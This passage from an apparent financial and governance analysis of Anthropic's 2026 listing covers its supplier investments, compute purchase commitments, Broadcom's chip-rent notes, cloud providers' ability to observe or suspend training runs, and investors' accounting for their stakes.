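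Google used an option in the agreement to buy another $10 billion of shares at the listing, which reduced the remaining facility to $10 billion. Google can waive its 14.99% ownership cap, as Amazon can waive its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the purchase agreement would have cut the number of shares if Google had exceeded an ownership threshold, and a rollover note would have covered the difference. Google ended up with 13.4%. If it invested the remaining $10 billion at $83 a share, it would own about 14.2% of the shares outstanding.

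If Anthropic's sales fell, Google's conditions could be harder on it than Amazon's. Google could withhold its money when Anthropic needed it. Amazon would keep paying as long as Anthropic kept adding capacity, although Anthropic might not want more capacity while its sales were falling.

Six other suppliers bought shares alongside Google in the private sale, which raised $26 billion in all. Nvidia paid $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each. A subsidiary of TSMC paid $500 million. AMD had already promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and this purchase replaced the first half of that promise.

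### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic owes its three cloud investors minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". In its October filing, these were $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion a week later. Anthropic raised the Microsoft figure to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus.

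| Supplier | Invested so far | Stake after the listing | Money still to come | What Anthropic must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6% (cap of 12%, probably on a wider share count) | Up to $15 billion, as capacity milestones are reached | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4% (cap of 14.99%) | Up to $10 billion, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other computing agreements | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
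| Microsoft | At least $1 billion | Small | Unclear; it pledged up to $5 billion in November 2025 | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | About 0.1% | Up to $42 billion in notes, for chip rent only | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years |

If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivers.

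Anthropic has no such minimum at SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX that rents it Nvidia chips. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there by 2029, but after an initial period either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short term. The companies have since lengthened the initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

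At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, SpaceXAI will charge about $3.1 billion a month. The Google and Amazon minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $2.3 billion a month combined. Anthropic could therefore lose a very large part of its computing on three months' notice, though it may spend well above those minimums, so these figures don't establish which supplier is largest. SpaceX, which was not among the suppliers that bought shares at the listing, has a clearer right to end its agreement than any reported for Amazon or Google.

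Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion in the amended filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of that is conditional or can be canceled. Some of it depends on another company obtaining finance, buildings or permits.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is the clearest public example of a company supplying AI computing on credit. The two signed it on 31 March 2026. A week later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would get several gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. The capacity will use TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

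An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic can cover the fee by giving Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the agreement's rule that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash". Anthropic therefore can't borrow from Broadcom to pay salaries or rent chips from Amazon.

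The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Anthropic doesn't pay in cash either, at least at first. Instead, the interest is added to the principal every quarter and then earns interest itself. If left unpaid, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year and $1.56 billion after five. If Anthropic used the whole $42 billion at once, the first year's interest would be about $3.9 billion.

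Notes that Anthropic issues during the agreement's "Breach Period" carry 13% interest. At that rate, $1 billion grows to about $1.90 billion in five years. The separate rate suggests that Anthropic could keep paying rent with notes after a breach, at least for a while. In that case, Broadcom would charge a higher interest rate before taking any step to recover the equipment.

Anthropic uses Broadcom's chips first and pays later, with interest. By contrast, when Alibaba paid for part of its Moonshot stake in cloud credits, Moonshot gave up shares first and used the computing afterwards. If a developer fails, its shareholders can be left with nothing, but it still owes money to its noteholders, who usually get paid first. In return, Broadcom gives up the chance of a large gain on Anthropic's shares, except on the $1 billion of stock it bought in November.

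The rent under the main Broadcom lease is about $125.2 billion over five years. If the notes apply to that lease and the rent is spread evenly, $42 billion would cover nearly seven quarters, or about a third of the total. That would get Anthropic through a long slump in sales but leave it with much more debt.

Broadcom has also found other lenders to cover some of the cost. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion in financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the "first lien" debt, which has the first claim on the new company's assets, and the investment firm Blackstone is supplying debt that ranks behind it. Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the first-lien part, which normally obliges the provider to make up the loss if used equipment is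 worth less than expected. Broadcom can therefore sell the chips for cash and still lose money later if Anthropic stops paying and nobody else wants them.

Anthropic warned in its filing that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom relies on Anthropic's payments as both its lessor and its lender, so it has good reason to want Anthropic to put revenue ahead of expensive research. But Broadcom isn't a cloud provider and doesn't run the machines. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease the chips, while other companies supply the buildings and power and manage the data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a way to depend less on cloud companies that compete with Anthropic. The plan also makes Anthropic more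 dependent on Broadcom, which has no rival to Claude.

### Influence without votes

These contracts can be read as keeping the cloud investors out of Anthropic's decisions. The voting rules are good evidence for that reading. Amazon and Google cannot elect a director, and the press accounts of the filing describe nothing like the veto Microsoft held over changes to OpenAI's structure. The ownership caps are weaker evidence, since the investors can waive them and the shares would carry no votes anyway.

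Having several suppliers also makes Anthropic less dependent on each one. Unlike OpenAI under its exclusive deal with Microsoft, Anthropic manages its computing "as a single, fungible pool", in the words of the filing quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic spent years on software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If Google objected to a training run, Anthropic could in principle run it elsewhere, though a run already under way would be harder to move.

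Moving its work to other providers would be expensive for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term capacity. This was one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter. If Anthropic took all its work away from Google, it would still owe Google an average of about $1.4 billion a month until 2033, which would discourage it from leaving even if Google had no vote.

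Amazon and Google have less power over Anthropic through their next instalment than Microsoft had over OpenAI through its next instalment in 2022. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale. Amazon and Google may still contribute $25 billion, about a fifth of that amount, so Anthropic could probably do without their money if the conditions became too awkward.

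Anthropic would find it much harder to cope without revenue growth. It had $70.7 billion in commitments falling due in the year after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would bring in about $68 billion, which would not cover those commitments, let alone salaries and other costs. Revenue rose 47% in that quarter, and with the new cash Anthropic is in no immediate trouble. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic would still have to pay its own bills if they did.

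A fall in demand would therefore strengthen the suppliers' position considerably. Google could defer its remaining money, and Anthropic might have to ask suppliers that compete with it for lower minimums. Broadcom's notes would help with the rent, but the capacity behind them may be less secure than it looks. Broadcom said in an April filing, reported by the business site Verdict, that Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

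The cloud investors have some influence even while Anthropic is growing. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned that this lets them see its prices and terms, and that they might put their own computing needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, one such competitor. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the agency, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

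Amazon would also hurt itself by withholding chips from Anthropic, because its shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, more than the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Zinner cautioned that the suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. On this evidence, Anthropic's leaders decide what to train. The suppliers have more influence over where the training happens and how much it costs to change plans, and that influence would grow quickly if Anthropic's sales fell.

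### What the redactions hide

US securities rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Anthropic blacked out many terms under these rules. According to Rijo, the redactions cover the price of each "pod" of chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding, the amount of capacity that unlocks Amazon's payments, and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares.

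Without the revenue targets, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would miss one after a mild slowdown or only after a collapse. Without the capacity figures, they can't tell how far Amazon's $15 billion ties Anthropic to Amazon's data centres. They also need the chip prices to work out whether Broadcom's 9% is the full cost of its credit, because a supplier can lend at low interest and recover the difference through higher rent.

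The cloud contracts are a bigger gap. Rijo's list of the October exhibits includes a chip lease, two office leases and agreements on directors' pay, but no contract for cloud services with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. Those contracts are the most likely to set out when a provider may suspend a customer, who gets chips first in a shortage and what the provider can learn about the work on its machines. SpaceX didn't file the agreement either. When staff at the US securities regulator asked about this in May, SpaceX argued that the 90-day exit meant it didn't have to.

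The suppliers' own filings add only a little information. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the documents its partners filed during 2026 and counted 18 relationships, of which only four were named on both sides. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which disclosed the deal in its own reports, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

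## Who can see, slow or stop a run while it is under way?

Anthropic's cloud contracts are secret, but how training runs work and cloud companies' published terms for ordinary customers show a good deal about who could interrupt a run. The developer decides nearly everything about what a model learns, while the cloud provider decides when the machines arrive, keeps them working and can switch them off. No public report describes a cloud provider stopping a training run for a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time).

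### From reservation to saved model

The developer first reserves chips for the run, often months before training begins. It chooses how many it wants and for how long, and the provider decides whether it can supply them and at what price. Microsoft sells reserved Azure capacity in blocks that customers can't cancel or return for a refund, and it evicts the customer when a block expires. A run that falls three weeks behind could lose its machines just before it finishes, unless the developer can extend the reservation.

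The provider also controls the delivery date, so it can slow a run without refusing anything. If only half of the chips arrive on time, the developer can wait, train at half speed or settle for a smaller model.

Once the machines work, the developer loads its code and data. It chooses the model's size, training data and training goal, and its software usually divides the work among the reserved chips. The provider chooses the building and the network and decides when to take machines out of service for maintenance.

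Chips fail so often that a developer renting them depends on the provider's technicians every day. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. Meta operated those machines itself, but a developer that rents has to reserve spare machines or wait for the provider to repair the broken ones. If repairs are slow, the developer may not be able to tell whether the provider is short of technicians or has put another customer first.

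To avoid starting again after each failure, the developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file containing the half-trained parameters and whatever else the run needs to resume. The developer decides how often to save checkpoints and where to keep them, normally on the provider's disks. A second copy elsewhere is good, cheap protection against being cut off. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection could copy in about 20 minutes.

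The developer normally decides when to stop a run, but the provider can revoke the developer's access or shut down the machines at any point. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help governments enforce AI rules, rates cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible" and notes that providers already do it widely. Cutting off one particular model is harder, because the provider would first have to know which machines were running it.

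### What the provider can observe

Providers typically can't inspect a customer's code or data, but they collect plenty of information about how customers use the machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that the providers often already gathered, mostly to improve their services, the measurements needed to recognise a large training run.

| What the provider can record | What it can work out | Can the customer disguise it? |
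|---|---|---|
| Chip types, chip counts and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and often on what kind of task | Yes, but probably at the cost of speed |
| Activity inside the chips and their memory | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Yes, but probably at the cost of speed |
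| Code, data and training settings | What the model is learning, and how | Providers don't normally collect these |

A cloud provider can roughly estimate from the bill alone how much computing a customer has done. Suppose Cloud C, the investor in the invented case, rents Lab L 14,000 H100s for 145 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. C can't tell from the bill whether L trained one large model or ten smaller ones, or spent part of the time serving customers. It also can't see L's computing at the other provider, although heavy traffic between the two sites might reveal it.

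In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet. Inference is less regular because it depends on when users send requests. Researchers have trained software to tell the two apart, and it has worked well on small numbers of chips.

Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity going into a single Nvidia H200 chip, ten million times a second. The 930 recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The moment when the chip updates the model's parameters made training particularly easy to recognise. An outside observer can take these measurements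 without the operator's help and without relying on the chip's own readings, which an operator can fake.

Customers may also try to hide their training, so *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) included 59 training tasks disguised as inference or ordinary computing, alongside 34 undisguised ones. Its classifier learned from more than 100 hours of hardware signals, collected without slowing the machines. An earlier method, which the paper cites, recognised inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but increased computing time by 1,200% to 5,300%, too much for a run lasting five months.

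A classifier that is 97% accurate could still produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large customers are secretly training, and the classifier is wrong 3% of the time in either direction, it will flag about 10 real cases and 30 innocent ones. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about a 5% error rate, given what might follow from wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. They also doubted that classifiers would perform as well in a working data centre as they do on tidy research data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference are becoming more alike, so their signals may become harder to tell apart.

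A cloud investor rarely needs a classifier to know that its largest customer is training a model. It cares much more about how good the model will be, but power and traffic readings don't show that. They also don't show what data the model was trained on or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. An investor is more likely to get this information through its contract. Microsoft negotiated access to OpenAI's models and confidential research methods, and FTC staff found that other cloud investors also received sensitive information from their partners.

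### Hiding the work from the machine's owner

Confidential computing lets customers rent a machine without trusting its owner. Customers can easily encrypt files on a disk or in transit, but chips normally have to decrypt data before they can work on it, and someone with enough control over the machine could then copy it. In confidential computing, the hardware keeps the data in a protected area that the owner's software can't read. The chip also produces a signed report of which software it has loaded, which customers can check before sending the key to their data. Nvidia's H100 and recent processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

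If confidential computing works as intended, the provider cannot copy the model or watch the training code run, even if it competes with the developer. It may also lose some of the detailed readings from inside the chips. But it still knows how many chips the developer is renting and how much power they use, and it can still turn them off.

The same technology could help regulators see more of a training run. Heim and colleagues suggested that developers could use it to prove that they had run a particular safety test, or left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

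### The legal right to suspend

Published cloud terms give providers broad rights to interrupt a customer's service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity is a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A dangerous training run could plausibly meet that test, even without an AI-specific law. Google Cloud gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but can act immediately to protect its systems or obey the law. Microsoft promises to suspend only the "minimum necessary part" of its service, and only for as long as the problem lasts.

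| | AWS, June 2026 | Google Cloud, April 2026 | Microsoft Azure, March 2019 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a customer that breaks the rules | Immediately on notice, if the breach is serious | After 24 hours to correct it, or immediately in some cases | Usually after notice |
| Suspending for unpaid bills | Immediately on notice | After any late payment | After at least 30 days' notice |
| Ending the contract when the customer has done nothing wrong | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No general right |
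| Government involvement | Immediate termination to comply with the law or a government request | Immediate termination if continuing would probably break the law | Not among the listed grounds for suspension |

A September update to Google's terms now lets the company terminate immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's serious breach cannot be fixed, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts.

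A suspension stops the run, but the developer may still be charged. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down a suspended project's existing workloads. AWS can keep charging a suspended customer, although it may choose not to. A developer paying $3 an hour for each of 20,000 reserved chips would lose about $10 million if they sat idle for a week, along with any training done since the last checkpoint.

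The developer could lose access to the model, too. AWS normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their files if they have paid. That promise doesn't apply if AWS ends the agreement because of a breach or at a government's request. Customers are also responsible for their own backups, which is another reason to keep a checkpoint elsewhere.

A provider that stopped a run without good reason would probably owe the developer much less than the delay cost. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and limits most other damages to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Google's terms have similar limits.

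A developer that has promised to spend $110 billion will have negotiated its own contract. Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* includes an addendum for a customer with a spending commitment, who must pay AWS a "Return Amount" if AWS terminates the addendum because of the customer's breach. This sample favours AWS, but a large customer could ask for a guaranteed delivery date, a longer notice period and the right to collect its model whatever happens. It would probably most want to remove the 30-day exit, since a run can easily take five months. It isn't public whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted limits on their own exit as strict as those on Anthropic's.

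### Why leaving is slow

A developer that no longer trusts its provider can't easily restart the run elsewhere. If the new provider has the same kind of Nvidia chip, most of the software will still work. Moving to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium takes much longer, because engineers have to rewrite the code they tuned for the old chips. They must also check that the new machines produce the same results, since small rounding differences can add up over a long run.

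Copying data is usually a smaller problem. The text used to train a language model may fit in tens or hundreds of terabytes, which a fast connection can move within a day. Large collections of video and old experiments take longer. At 100 gigabits a second, ten petabytes would take more than nine days. Some providers also charge for moving data out of their cloud.

The developer then has to find enough chips. Large clusters are scarce, so a provider with 20,000 linked chips free at short notice can charge a high price. A developer that couldn't find enough would probably delay research before it cut off paying customers. Delaying research could free a lot of capacity. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent serving customers. It could therefore manage with much less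 computing without disappointing many users, but its next model would be late.

Credits make leaving even more expensive, because Lab L would forfeit the $450 million or more left after its run. A spending commitment has a similar effect. Under Microsoft's standard terms, services that a customer has committed to buy but hasn't used expire at the end of the term. So a developer may keep training with a provider it dislikes because it has already paid.

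### When the power came into play

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft had then investigated. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

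The episode also showed how little a provider may notice. In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people. Journalists with inside sources had to point it to the right records. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to move it to Amazon. A cut-off is mostly an inconvenience for a customer that has that much warning and another provider willing to accept it, but a developer in the middle of a training run would have much more trouble moving.

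Microsoft's arguments with OpenAI were about slowing a run. OpenAI could take its Dota 2 project to Google in 2017, but by 2024 it needed Microsoft's agreement to use Oracle's machines. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI employees thought Microsoft would be to blame if a competitor reached AGI first, because it wasn't supplying enough computing power. Microsoft was short of machines too, so the shortage was probably not an attempt to punish OpenAI, though a deliberate slowdown might have looked much the same to OpenAI.

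The US government came closer to cutting Anthropic off from its suppliers in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so his statement, taken literally, would have barred them from renting Anthropic the machines it trains on.

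The formal designation in March appears to have been much narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. According to *Amazon, Google And Microsoft Keep Anthropic AI For Clients* (Haider, 2026), defence suppliers had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their Pentagon work. This affected the cloud companies mainly as sellers of Claude, and neither account describes any requirement that they stop supplying computing to Anthropic.

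All three companies kept Claude available for work outside defence. Google said the designation "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic" on other projects, as reported in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). A Google engineering executive also said he had no plans to change his part of the relationship, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026).

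The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one in a parallel case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

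The cloud companies' support was never seriously tested, because they could keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. They would have had to choose between the two if the government had insisted on Hegseth's original version. Under AWS's published terms, a government request would have been enough for AWS to end an ordinary customer's account immediately, without a court order.

The lack of a known case of a provider interfering with a frontier training run is only modest evidence that it never happens, because few companies train such models and both sides have reasons to keep a dispute quiet. A late delivery or a slow repair would be easy to hide, though an outright shutdown of a major run would be difficult to conceal for long, particularly at a listed company like Anthropic.

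### What owning shares adds

Microsoft switched off storage used by the Israeli military, which was only a customer. Any cloud provider can do the same, and holding nonvoting shares in the customer doesn't add to this power. An investor gains extra power through the terms it negotiates alongside its shares, such as Microsoft's former exclusivity at OpenAI or control over the next instalment of its investment. A provider with no stake could negotiate some of these terms, but a young developer is more likely to grant them to the company paying for its first large cluster.

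Owning shares makes an investor less likely to use its power over a run, at least when the stake is large. If Amazon stopped an important run and Anthropic's shares fell 10% from the listing price, Amazon would lose about $16 billion, more than the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic must spend with it. Stopping the run would also frighten Amazon's other cloud customers, a risk that deters any provider.

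But a minority shareholder bears only part of the loss. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and all of Gemini, its own competing family of models. If an interruption cost Anthropic $100 billion in value, Google would lose about $13 billion on its shares. Google could still gain overall if Gemini gained more than the combined total of that loss, the lost cloud business and any legal costs. So the stake discourages interference but doesn't rule it out, and it is a weaker deterrent against a short delay that nobody could prove was deliberate.

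The same incentives apply when there is a good reason to stop a run. If Amazon's engineers suspected that a run was dangerous, acting on that suspicion would put the value of the shares Amazon holds at risk. SpaceX, which bought no shares alongside the other suppliers at the listing, would probably have less to lose.

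## Do company accounts treat the cloud investor as in control?

Microsoft and Amazon do not count OpenAI or Anthropic as part of their own businesses. Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a company it can influence. Amazon accounts for Anthropic as an investment whose value goes up and down, even though it carried that investment at $238.7 billion in September 2026.

Under US accounting rules, an investor that controls a company must consolidate it, which means adding all of the company's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. A majority of the votes normally establishes control. Where voting rights don't determine who has control, accountants look for a "primary beneficiary", a party with both power over the activities that most affect the company's results and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. An investor without that power doesn't qualify, however large its financial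 exposure. In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) said it doesn't consolidate Anthropic or OpenAI because it lacks this power.

A cloud investor would not want to consolidate the AI company it funds, because consolidation cancels sales between the two companies. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 describe this rule, which is the usual one. If Amazon had to consolidate Anthropic, Amazon's reported revenue would exclude everything Anthropic pays Amazon Web Services.

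An investor with "significant influence" over a company but no control uses the equity method, which means it records its share of the company's profit or loss. Accountants presume that an investor has this influence if it holds at least 20% of the voting stock, and that it doesn't if it holds less. Evidence can overturn either presumption. Signs of influence include a board seat, large dealings between the two companies, and one company's dependence on the other's technology.

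| Treatment | When it applies | What the investor records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | A majority of votes, or power over the main activities plus significant exposure | All of the company's revenue, costs and debts, with sales between the two cancelled | Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, for OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Equity method | Significant influence, presumed at 20% of votes | A percentage of the company's profit or loss | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |
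| Last observed price | Private shares held without significant influence | A gain or loss when someone pays a new price for similar shares | Amazon's Anthropic preferred stock before the listing |
| Fair value, outside profit | Debt that the investor might sell | An estimate each quarter, with gains kept out of profit until sale or conversion | Amazon's Anthropic notes |

### Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

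Microsoft used the equity method for OpenAI even when it had no votes there, possibly because OpenAI's business was a limited liability company. For many such companies, accountants apply the equity method to stakes as small as 3% to 5%. Microsoft did not consolidate OpenAI, even though it could veto mergers and restructuring. Accountants usually treat a right to block unusual changes as protection for the investor rather than as power to run the company.

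Under the equity method, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduces its profits. Microsoft reported that these losses cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income, mainly because of OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft still counts all of Azure's sales to OpenAI as revenue. At a 27% stake, if OpenAI spends another $100 on Azure, Microsoft records $100 of cloud revenue and, further down its accounts, about $27 of OpenAI's extra loss.

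Amazon has less formal influence over Anthropic, so it records changes in the value of its holdings but no share of Anthropic's losses. This makes its accounts look much better. In the first quarter of 2026, it raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $12.3 billion after a funding round. It also recorded a $4.5 billion profit from converting some notes into shares, although it sold nothing. That gain had built up over several years in "other comprehensive income", which adds to shareholders' equity without passing through profit, until the conversion moved it into profit.

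The second quarter was more extreme, with Amazon (2026) reporting $53.4 billion of non-operating pre-tax income, primarily from Anthropic, against $27.5 billion of operating income. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, up from the $380 billion that Fortune (2026) gave as the basis for Amazon's March figures. No comparable round followed in the third quarter, and the adjustment to the preferred stock fell to $39 million. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% from a year earlier. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) attributed the decline mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the year-earlier quarter.

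Amazon bought into the round that valued the company at $965 billion, so it is fair to worry that it helped set the price that marked up its own shares. It can't have set that price alone, though, because it put in $5 billion of the $65 billion raised.

The November listing will probably give Amazon another large gain. The preferred stock Amazon held became about 1.64 billion common shares, which had been on its books at $56.40 each. At the $83 offer price, they were worth about $44 billion more than their book value. If Amazon follows its earlier practice, it should also move roughly another $23 billion into profit from the notes that converted at the listing. The amounts will depend on the share price and any discount Amazon applies to shares it can't freely sell.

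Alphabet, Google's parent, reveals less. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it attributes its investment gains "largely" to "a private company" that it doesn't name. Its private holdings total roughly $125 billion, about 31% of its annual revenue. The Anthropic shares Google held before the listing would have been worth about $97 billion at the price of the last funding round, so the company is very likely Anthropic, although Alphabet doesn't confirm it.

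None of these gains gave Amazon or Google a vote. Amazon could have held a 23.6% stake by waiving its cap, but that wouldn't automatically have triggered the equity method, because the 20% presumption applies to voting stock. It would have made it harder to judge whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Amazon has no board seat, but Anthropic relies on it for chips, computing and sales, and accountants can treat such dealings as evidence of influence.

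### One set of notes, two values

Cape Fear Advisors compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that, on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion. The notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon valued each share at about $79.44 and Anthropic at $70.91. Both values were well above the $58.90 a share that investors had paid in the last round.

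Neither company had a market price for the notes, so both had to estimate what a buyer would pay. The estimates depended on assumptions about when Anthropic would go public, at what price, and how much a buyer would deduct for being unable to sell immediately. Amazon's filings list all of these among its inputs.

Anthropic's credit risk can't explain much of the $15.7 billion gap between the two estimates. Cape Fear Advisors points out that a debt's fair value is lower when the borrower is shaky, but the principal here is only $6.2 billion. Nearly all the value comes from the right to shares, which doesn't depend on Anthropic finding cash to repay a loan. Under US rules, a borrower also generally has to value its debt as a holder would, so the two estimates should be fairly close. Different guesses about the listing, or about the discount for waiting, are a more plausible cause. Amazon's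 figure implies a 4% discount to the eventual $83, and Anthropic's implies a 15% discount.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the claim was worth $152.8 billion at $83 a share, more than either company had recorded. Both companies can now start from a quoted share price, which should narrow the gap.

These notes make Anthropic's reported losses hard to interpret. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so does what it owes noteholders, and it records the increase as a charge. That charge was $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. Its operating loss over the same period was about $1.3 billion, based on figures Rijo reported. According to Zitron, OpenAI had a similar charge of $41.55 billion in 2025, connected with its conversion to a for-profit company.

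Cape Fear Advisors sums up the pattern as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge", and gives Amazon's $12.3 billion gain on preferred stock as an example. The rule works for notes but is doubtful for that example, because a company doesn't normally revalue its own ordinary or preferred shares through profit. EconoTimes attributes Anthropic's $72.4 billion fair-value charge for the first half of the year to convertible notes, derivative liabilities and agreements to issue shares later, and doesn't mention preferred stock as a source.

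### A credit in both sets of books

The invented deal between Cloud C and Lab L shows how an investment becomes revenue. C gives L $400 million in cash and $600 million in credits in return for shares. We assume that the shares really are worth $1 billion and that each dollar of credit costs C 50 cents to honour.

| Event | Cloud C's books | Lab L's books |
|---|---|---|
| C makes the investment | Shares up $1,000 million; cash down $400 million; computing owed to L up $600 million | Cash up $400 million; prepaid computing up $600 million; shareholders' equity up $1,000 million |
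| L uses C's machines for the run | Computing owed down $146 million; revenue up $146 million; costs up $73 million | Prepaid computing down $146 million; research expense up $146 million |
| L pays the other provider | No entry | Cash down $62 million; research expense up $62 million |
| A new investor pays 50% more per share | Shares up $500 million, recorded as a gain | No revaluation of the existing shares |

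C can't record the $600 million as revenue when it signs the deal. It owes L computing, and it earns the revenue as L uses that computing. Amazon treats prepayments for its cloud services the same way. Alibaba's escrow arrangement with Moonshot would therefore give Alibaba a secure source of future revenue, but Alibaba shouldn't report the money as sales until Moonshot has used the computing.

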